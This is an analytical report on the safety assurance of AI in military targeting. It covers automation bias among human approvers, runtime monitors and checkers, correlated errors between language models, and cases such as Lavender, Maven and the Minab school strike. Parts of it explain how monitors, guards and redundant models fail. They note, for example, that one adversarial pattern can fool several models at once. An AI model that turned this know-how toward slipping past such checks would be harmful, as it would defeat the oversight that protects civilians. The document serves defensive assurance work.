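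Advice also affects moral judgments, including the kind an approver makes when weighing civilian deaths against a military gain. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with a robot or human adviser, then chose how to divide losses between soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study does not measure a miss rate, but it gives reason to doubt that an approver judges proportionality independently of the model's recommendation.

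### Fluent explanations

For language models, the closest evidence comes from medicine. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column shows how often the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4.

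| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25 to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 63 to 80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best overall, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone. So an explanation can help, but the ranked list made radiologists much more likely to repeat the model's errors, perhaps because it resembles the way doctors weigh alternatives. An intelligence summary that ranks competing hypotheses would look equally careful.

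According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent text by itself increases over-reliance, but found no study that tested this directly.

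The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

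The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took a little extra effort. An approval screen would probably have the same effect if operators could approve a target with one click but had to write a reason for refusing it.

### How engineers estimate human error

Safety engineers use human reliability analysis to turn such findings into error probabilities for human tasks. The analyst lists the mistakes a person could make, works out how each could contribute to an accident, and estimates its probability. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) is an early guide to the method. HSE's figures for industrial operators are estimates of this kind.

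Some methods start from a basic probability of failure and multiply it by factors for conditions such as time, stress, training and task complexity. Suppose a check fails once in 100 cases in good conditions. If haste makes failure five times as likely and conflicting reports double that, the check fails once in 10. These multipliers are invented, but they show how easily such conditions could remove the whole margin that the running example depends on from an approver's check.

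A second approver helps less than it seems, because both approvers may miss the same errors. If two people each miss one error in ten independently, both will miss one in 100. But if they read the same summary, or the second sees that the first has approved, the second might miss half of the errors the first missed, and one in 20 would get past both. Nuclear analysts sometimes set a minimum for the probability that several human failures occur together, because their methods may not capture every reason why people fail together.

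Engineers also test these estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the lessons of an international study that compared several methods' predictions with how operating crews performed. The figures come mostly from industrial plants, so an army would need its own measurements of officers reviewing a model's nominations.

### What different miss rates would mean

The table applies several miss rates to the 100,000 nominations in the running example. The middle column assumes that the model errs once in 1,000 nominations, and the last assumes 20 errors in 1,000, the best result among the model tests compared earlier.

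| Errors the approver misses | Wrongful strikes, 1 error in 1,000 | Wrongful strikes, 20 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 20 |
| 8.3%, as when cadets switched to wrong advice | 8 | 166 |
| 10% | 10 | 200 |
| 30%, as with radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning | 30 | 600 |
| 50% | 50 | 1,000 |

If human reviewers miss 50 per cent of the model's errors, the model could err no more than once in 50,000 nominations for the campaign to stay within one wrongful strike.

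An average miss rate also does not show which errors get through. Suppose the model makes 100 errors, of which 90 are obvious, such as coordinates in the sea, and ten are plausible, such as targeting a civilian who shares a phone with a fighter. If the approver misses 1 per cent of the obvious errors and 60 per cent of the plausible ones, about seven get through, and six of those are plausible.

If the developer then removes all the obvious errors, the model errs a tenth as often, but six wrongful strikes remain and the approver's miss rate rises from 7 to 60 per cent. Real errors will not divide so neatly, but those that remain as a model improves are likely to be harder for people to catch, because models are often misled by thin or conflicting evidence, which also misleads people. Multiplying the model's average error rate by the approver's average miss rate on ordinary cases would therefore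 underestimate the risk of wrongful strikes.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. In an interview about the kill chain feature the institute produced with Airwars, Khlaaf argued that people under the time pressure of war accept an AI's recommendations without corroborating them, so human approval becomes a formality.

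In a statement during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, published in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026), Khlaaf also argues that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is too unreliable for decision support. This follows strictly only if approvers catch no errors. If an approver misses one error in ten, the model can be allowed to err ten times as often as it could in an autonomous weapon. In the running example, that raises the limit from one error in 100,000 to one in 10,000, but 20 errors in 1,000 is still 200 times that limit. Khlaaf's conclusion therefore holds in this example even with a fairly good approver.

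The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) also finds that both kinds of system affect the human role in targeting, but it sees a key difference in the scope of their use.

Defenders of human approval can reply that many experiments use amateurs with no reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this reply, counting nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and had no stake in the answers. All four studies that found none had experts do tasks that matched their own work, and three other studies with such experts found only weak signs of automation bias.

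A trial in real clinics suggests the same. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a language model with notes by doctors who did not, and found no sign that doctors had copied the model. Those doctors could question and examine the patient, which gave them information independent of the model. The comparison did not measure how many of the model's errors they caught.

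Khlaaf also describes a case in which the Israeli military's translation software mistook a word like "payment" for "payload" and people went onto a target list as a result. Someone caught the mistake, which shows that reviewers can catch such errors, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from this case because unnoticed errors leave no similar record.

The reply is right that expertise and independent information help, but it does not establish that approvers stop 99 errors in 100. The radiologists who followed wrong advice were experts working in their own field. There is less evidence on authority to refuse, since none of the target identification experiments had a commander waiting for approvals. Kahn and colleagues warn that bad decisions can follow even when no individual is biased, if standing procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants.

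### Earning credit for approval

An assurance case could reasonably claim some credit for approval under four conditions:

- The approver sees the original intercepts or images, and at least one source that the model has not processed.
- The approver records a judgment before seeing the model's.
- The flow of nominations leaves enough time to check each one.
- Refusing a target takes no more effort than approving it and does not harm the approver's career.

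Time may be the hardest condition to meet. In Anthropic's test of linking social media accounts, a person would need about two and a half hours just to read one set of posts. If each of 1,000 daily nominations rested on that much material, reading it all would take more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts.

Recording a judgment before seeing the model's advice takes fewer resources, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance, but it is not enough by itself. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents, the West Point cadets, and Holbrook's participants all answered before they saw the advice, and many still deferred to it. A force could therefore hold any strike on which the approver and the model initially disagreed until someone else has investigated.

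Even when all four conditions hold, the miss rate needs measuring. One way is error seeding, in which testers slip known errors into the approver's normal work:

1. Testers collect wrong nominations that the model has actually made, and sort them by type.
2. They insert these among real nominations, in the same format and without telling the approvers which are which.
3. They count how many the approvers accept, separately for each type of error and for busy and quiet shifts.
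4. They weight the results by how often the model makes each type of error.

As in tests of the model, a claim that approvers miss no more than one error in ten requires them to catch 29 errors in a row, and a claim that they miss no more than one in 100 requires 299. Here too, results count for less when the cases are not independent, for instance if the same three tired officers review all 299 errors.

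If the force seeds one error in every 1,000 nominations, about as rare as the model's own errors in the example, it would take 299 days to present 299 seeded errors. At one in 20, the test would take six days, but approvers who see errors that often are likely to become more alert than usual. The force could keep seeding at the higher rate throughout the campaign so that the test conditions match normal work, but approvers would have to spend time on the false cases.

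The errors collected in the first step are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody eventually noticed. The most plausible errors may be missing, so the measured miss rate is probably too low. Testers can add difficult cases from exercises where they know everyone's identity, but they would have to guess how common such cases are in war.

Testers must also count the correct nominations that approvers refuse, since an approver who refuses everything catches every seeded error. Rejecting correct information can kill civilians too. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

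Seeding errors also creates a hazard. An approver who accepts a seeded error has approved an attack on the wrong person or place. A separate mechanism has to stop that approval from reaching a weapon, and the assurance case has to cover that mechanism too.

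## Engineering studies of designs that limit the effect of an error

When engineers cannot prove that a component is reliable enough, they often surround it with simpler protections and base the safety claim on those. Britain's Military Aviation Authority calls for this kind of mitigation through design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast it with attempts to show that the AI itself is trustworthy. In the strictest version of this approach, the safety case does not rely on the AI, much as US fuze engineers may assume that a software-controlled trigger always fails.

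### A complex doer and a simple checker

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A newly installed system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce a general design, in which a simple mechanism watches a complex controller and overrides it when necessary. The complex controller here was a person, but it could equally be a neural network. The design works in four steps:

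1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the action would keep the system within a defined set of safe states.
3. If so, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If not, the mechanism changes the action or hands control to a simple backup.

In a doer/checker design, one component acts and another monitors it. In the version called Simplex, a verified backup controller takes over when the high-performance controller is about to violate a safety condition. The monitor must trigger the switch while the backup can still succeed. A car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour, for example, cannot brake in time if it is only two feet away. For a weapon, the limit is the last moment it can still abort or divert.

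The proof of the checker does not depend on how the doer works, so engineers need not repeat it when the doer changes. An army could replace a language model every two weeks without weakening the proof. The army would still have to find out whether the new model sends more wrong nominations to the checker.

Hobbs and colleagues define safety as limits on physical quantities, such as keeping two aircraft at least 30 metres apart. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that work on such filters has concentrated on hazards like collisions and leaving the road, rather than on whether a high-level command makes sense. Even a perfect filter of this kind would not stop a drone from flying to the wrong house.

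### When engineers may multiply the probabilities

Two complex programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands will usually fail together more than once in a million demands. A demand that causes one program to fail is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found an exception, for a checker so simple that it may contain no dangerous flaw at all. If it has none, it stops every failure of the complex part. If it has one, the analyst assumes the worst, that it fails whenever the complex part does. This gives:

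probability of system failure ≤ (probability that the complex part fails) × (probability that the checker has a flaw)

One example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A second, hard-wired system was far simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design had no faults. An assessor who was 99 per cent sure it had no faults could claim one failure in 100,000 demands for the pair. In practice the assessor is also unsure of both numbers, and those doubts may be linked, which makes the calculation harder.

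In the running example, if a model errs once in 1,000 nominations and an assessor is 99 per cent sure that its checker is flawless, the same calculation gives a combined rate of one in 100,000, which is the limit. That rate is an average of two very different outcomes. There is a 99 per cent chance of no wrongful strikes over the campaign and a 1 per cent chance of as many as 100. An official who agreed to "at most one" may not have meant to accept that risk.

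Littlewood and Rushby define "flawless" by the failures that matter to the safety of the whole system, because a component's own detailed requirements are often wrong. A program that applies an incomplete list of hospitals exactly as specified is correct but not flawless in this sense.

Aviation suggests that the danger lies in incomplete safety requirements. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by software failing to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that left out a hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

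### Fixed limits and no-strike lists

Some rules are easy to check without any AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe while it stays inside an assigned block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary. A weapon could have the same protection, along with a clock that ends its mission and a counter that limits its attacks. The counter is crude but useful, because a weapon limited to five attacks cannot make more than five wrongful ones, however badly its model performs.

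Limits on the type of target are harder, because something has to recognise the type. A physical measurement is occasionally enough. For example, a ship's defences could engage only objects approaching at more than three times the speed of sound. Radar can verify that speed, and no airliner can reach it, although a friendly missile might. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for changes to the task that make such checks possible, such as running an autonomous shuttle on rails instead of among pedestrians. But a task simple enough for a speed threshold leaves little for a generative model to do.

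A no-strike list is a register of places that a force must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. A short program can compare each nomination with it:

1. Read the coordinates of the nominated target.
2. Draw a circle around them large enough to cover the weapon's effects and any error in the location.
3. Reject the nomination if the circle touches a listed site.

This would have blocked many of the strikes on hospitals and refugee camps in Drinkall's simulations. Like the hospital rule, it depends on a complete list and correct coordinates. It would not protect an ordinary house or a family's car.

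The value of such rules depends mainly on the share of wrong nominations they cover. If a perfect checker covers a share *c* of them, it divides the number of wrongful strikes by 1/(1 − *c*):

| Share of wrong nominations the rules cover | Risk reduction factor | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 80 |
| 50% | 2 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 |

The running example needs errors to be reduced by a factor of 100. If the rules cover only a fifth of the errors, proving the program correct does little to achieve this. Out of every 100 errors, an average of 80 would remain with a program proved correct, compared with 80.2 if the program had a 1 per cent chance of a flaw. An army would do better to collect wrong nominations from exercises and past operations and count how many its rules would have stopped.

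### Checkable sources and abstention

A program can check the sources of a model that summarises intelligence, even though the model takes no action that a geofence could block. The developer requires the model to attach a document number and an exact quotation to every statement, and the program deletes any statement whose quotation does not appear in that document. This should remove nearly all invented quotations, but it would not remove real quotations that fail to support the statement or quotations from a faulty translation. The confusion of "payment" with "payload" that Khlaaf described would pass the check if the program searched only the translated text.

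Bloomfield and Rushby argue more broadly that, in some applications, it does not matter how a model reached an answer, provided the answer passes an independent check. This works well for computer code or a schedule, which conventional tools can test, but no such tool can test whether a summary misleads its reader. Restricting a model to documents supplied by the user reduces errors but does not eliminate them. They cite a system that extracted data from materials science papers with precision of around 90 per cent, meaning about 100 of every 1,000 extracted items were wrong.

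A developer can also let the model abstain when it is uncertain, and disagreement between models is one sign of uncertainty. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of the models was right 72 per cent of the time. Abstaining unless all nine agreed would have left 319 pairs, on which the models were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

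A user who accepted only unanimous answers would therefore have cut the error rate from 28 to about 9 per cent, but would have had no answer in two cases out of three. An analyst can read those cases. A weapon that abstains that often is safer for civilians but may miss many of the attackers it was meant to stop.

### Tasks whose errors people can undo

A force can also restrict the model to work in which a mistake does no lasting harm. Suppose the model only decides the order in which analysts read intercepted messages. If it ranks a message too low, an analyst still reads the original later and forms an independent view. The error rate is unchanged, but most errors only cause a delay.

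An error is recoverable only if someone has time to notice it before anyone acts on it. In Airwars's fictional attack, a doubtful translation was recoverable until its wording triggered an emergency protocol that left the analyst three minutes for the review. A claim that errors are recoverable must therefore cover urgent procedures as well as routine ones. It must also include attack warnings, because a low priority ranking may delay them until they are useless.

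### Guards that need the same judgment

The checks so far deal with locations, times, quotations and list entries. But most wrongful engagements that worry people depend on whether a particular person is a civilian. A monitor that could determine this reliably would solve the problem that the model was supposed to solve.

Bloomfield and Rushby analyse this difficulty for self-driving cars. They separate perception, which builds a picture of the surroundings, from action, which uses the picture to decide what to do. Conventional software can often check an action against the picture. Checking the picture is much harder, since recognising a pedestrian usually takes machine learning. They compare eight arrangements, which come down to five main cases:

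| Arrangement | Strength of the safety claim |
|---|---|
| AI with no guard | None |
| Guard checks actions against the AI's own picture | None, because a wrong picture misleads both |
| Guard uses a separate picture from a second AI | None, because either picture may be wrong |
| Several AI systems build one shared picture, and a guard checks actions against it | Weak |
| Any guarded arrangement above, plus a conventional backup that needs no AI | Strong, for the hazards the backup covers |

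A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how a system can fail even when it detects the danger. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software alternated between classifying her as a vehicle and as "other", then between a bicycle and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same labels would have had the same problem.

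Bloomfield and Rushby see a use for guards that rely on machine learning. Nuclear plants layer their protections so that a limiting system handles most problems and the shutdown system rarely has to act. An AI guard in a car could likewise prevent most emergencies and leave the rest to a conventional emergency brake. The brake would then intervene rarely enough to be tolerable, but the strong safety claim would still depend on the brake.

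Targeting has no obvious equivalent of the brake. Holding fire is simple and avoids wrongful engagements, but something has to trigger it. A conservative guard could hold fire whenever it detects anyone near the target, without judging who is a civilian. This might suit a strike on an empty depot, although detecting people reliably may require machine learning. In an inhabited town, the guard would block nearly every attack, and a force that wanted to attack there would soon switch it off.

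### Independently written programs

If no simple check exists, the natural alternative is a second complex one. Software engineers tried this long before language models, using a method called N-version programming. Several teams separately write the same program, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

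Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working alone from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference version.

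Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

The students made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder, not because they had copied from one another. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie in a straight line in two different ways. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. The study had claimed only that calculations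 assuming independence overstate the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions were useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, in three programming languages and from five coding tools. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

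Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 cases in a million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting removed the failures confined to one program in a group, but those 419 remained because a majority of the group's programs failed together.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Groups of five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote every version, the group achieved less than 30 per cent of the gain possible with independent failures.

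### Two models that make the same mistake

These programs were written once and then ran as ordinary software. A second language model that checks nominations has to judge each case anew, but the same arithmetic applies. If two models each err on 5 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both err on 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If the second model repeats 60 per cent of the first model's errors, both err on 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.60), twelve times as many.

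The 60 per cent in this example is an assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure, but for a different measure. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. This shows that models share misconceptions, but not how often the second model is wrong when the first is.

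Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for that chance. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

probability that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The table applies it to two models that each err 5 per cent of the time. The measured correlations come from other tasks, on which the models erred more often, so they are only a guide.

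| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.25 (model outputs in Gorbett and colleagues) | 1.4% | 29% |
| 0.39 (average in Kohli) | 2.1% | 42% |
| 0.58 | 3.0% | 60% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 5.0% | 100% |

If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would have a risk reduction factor of 20. With the measured correlations, the factor is between about 2.4 and 3.5, which is below the minimum of 10 for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

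Adding more models to a panel helps little. Kohli calculated that nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and that adding more similar models would never raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

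A tester who measures correlations between pairs of models may also underestimate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. No vote or choice among the models' answers could have got those 17 right. The count is small, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent.

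### Where shared errors come from

One cause is a shared base model. Kim and colleagues found that two Meta models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99.8 per cent of such questions, although the two have no publicly stated connection. A buyer therefore cannot judge from the suppliers' names whether two models are different.

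Shared training data is another likely cause, since developers draw on much of the same public text. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on models' internal signals, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the signals, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Picking a more accurate second model may matter more than picking one from another company.

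Two unrelated models also fail together if they receive the same bad input, such as a mistranslated message or a phone registered to the wrong person. An enemy can arrange this. Bloomfield and Rushby note that researchers have made small stickers that cause image software to misread road signs, and altered images that disrupt any classifier. If one such pattern fools both models, the correlation between their failures measured on ordinary images no longer applies.

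A program can detect some shared errors without an answer key, and with little computation, by asking each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "this vehicle is hostile" and "this vehicle is not hostile". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and the program can block the nomination. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of model outputs, this check detected 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors, depending on how they set up the comparison. It cannot detect the error when models consistently call a harmless vehicle hostile, and better models are more likely to err in that way.

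Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that validating independence between complex systems is infeasible, because showing that two systems almost never fail together takes as many tests as showing that one very reliable system almost never fails. Nuclear engineers get more from redundancy by measuring different things, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Targeting could similarly require separate kinds of evidence, such as an intercepted call and a direct observation by someone who has not seen the transcript. Having two models read the same transcript would give less protection, because an error in it could mislead both.

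### How much credit each design earns

| Design | Risk reduction it can claim | Uses it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and number of attacks | Strong against attacks outside the limits, none inside them | Directing a weapon; area limits also suit nominations |
| No-strike look-up | Strong for listed sites with correct coordinates; overall factor depends on coverage | Nominations and weapons |
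| Check that quotations exist | Strong against invented quotations, none against misread ones | Summaries, and the reasons given for nominations |
| Abstention | About 3 in one experiment; needs measuring for each task | Summaries and nominations; weapons only where holding fire is acceptable |
| Second language model | About 2.4 to 3.5 at the measured correlations; no established figure against deception | All three, as a supplement |
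| Restriction to recoverable tasks | Fewer harmful consequences, with the same error rate | Summaries, if people return to the originals in time |

As with human approval, multiplying these factors would overstate the protection, because the errors left over tend to be harder to catch. Even this optimistic calculation exceeds the limit of one wrongful strike. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong nominations over the campaign, and fixed limits and no-strike lists stop 20 of them. A second model that misses 29 to 42 per cent of the other 80 leaves 23 to 34. An approver who misses one in ten of those lets through two or three wrongful strikes. If the first model errs 20 times in 1,000, as in the best test result described earlier, the total is between 46 and 67.

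A weapon that attacks without approval has no approver to catch the 23 to 34 errors that remain even in the more favourable case. Its designers would therefore have to confine it to places and targets where a simple physical check can rule out civilians.

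## What military operations have shown

If some failures appear only in real use, as in Cummings's crash data, an assurance case also needs evidence from operations. Armed forces have let software identify targets in combat for more than twenty years. But most of the public record concerns older classifiers and databases, whose mistakes are poor evidence of a language model's error rate.

### Patriot and Lavender

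During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three people. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software worked as specified, but the specified criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have fired.

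Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, calls automated air defence the closest comparison for AI in targeting. Air defence systems can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Their attacks on friendly aircraft are also unusually easy to count, because an air force knows which aircraft it sent up and notices when one doesn't return, whereas an attacker has no list of the civilians in an enemy town.

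Lavender, an Israeli classifier and not a generative model, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must examine every target independently.

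If the officers' figures are right, Lavender made about 100 errors per 1,000 people, a hundred times the limit in the running example, and one officer could approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours. The 90 per cent figure may also overstate how many targets were lawful. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites it as the share of targets that were legitimate, but Abraham's sources had checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas. Hamas also employed civilians, so a correct label could still lead to an unlawful attack.

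### Maven and language models in the Iran campaign

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the main US targeting software was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepts and documents. A user can select a possible target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as they could have struck without it.

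Only part of this system is generative. Image-recognition models label objects in satellite and drone pictures, and a separate algorithm ranks the weapons available for a strike. Language models answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work during the campaign.

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and writes that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude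 with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

These accounts may partly describe the same work, since a model that sorts and ranks an existing list could appear to have suggested everything on it. Nobody has published the model's outputs from the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its work was summarising and how much was nominating.

In a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". Stanley concluded that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to expand it to more than three million users. The statement gives no error rate for the software or the strikes.

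Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are for Maven's image recognition, and later versions may do better. But if the language model summarises mistaken detections, its summary will repeat the mistakes even if the model invents nothing.

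| Part of the targeting process | Generative? | Role | Public evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | No | Stores records of known sites | Out-of-date entries, but no error rate |
| Maven's image recognition | No | Labels objects in images | About 60% correct in 2024, below 30% in bad conditions |
| Maven's weapon matching | Not described as generative | Ranks the weapons available for a strike | None |
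| Claude, through Palantir's tools | Yes | Summarises and answers questions; accounts differ on target lists | None |

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian media reported 175 deaths. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base and found that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at around the same time. In March, officials told the newspaper that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

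The school building had once been part of the base. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. But US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, relied on coordinates from outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

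According to a later *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which The Decoder summarises, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. It remains unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional military procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

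Most of the evidence suggests that a language model was not the source of the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably a common human error, not new technology. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who built the target lists. They say the compound was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* gives a similar account, in which a system like Maven processed an old database entry quickly and without enough human review.

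Küsters and Conradie disagree, writing that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. Their support for this claim is weak. They cite a Substack post and a *Guardian* article whose title presents AI as having taken the blame for something "far more worrying". O'Connor cites media reports that officials also mentioned over-reliance on AI, but that could mean that people trusted a ranked list too much, not that a language model invented a target.

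People and poorly connected databases most likely produced the error, and fast software may have helped carry it through to a strike. There is no good public evidence that a generative model selected the school, but nobody has shown that Claude played no part. The public doesn't know whether Claude summarised a document about the compound or helped to rank it, what the approving officer saw, or how long that officer spent on the decision.

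The strike is a problem for an assurance case even if Claude never processed anything about the site, because one outdated record could defeat several safeguards at once. A model that summarised the record perfectly would have described the school as a naval facility. A second model reading the same record would have produced the same description, and an approver who checked the summary against its source would have found no error. A no-strike program would also have allowed the attack if its list came from the same database.

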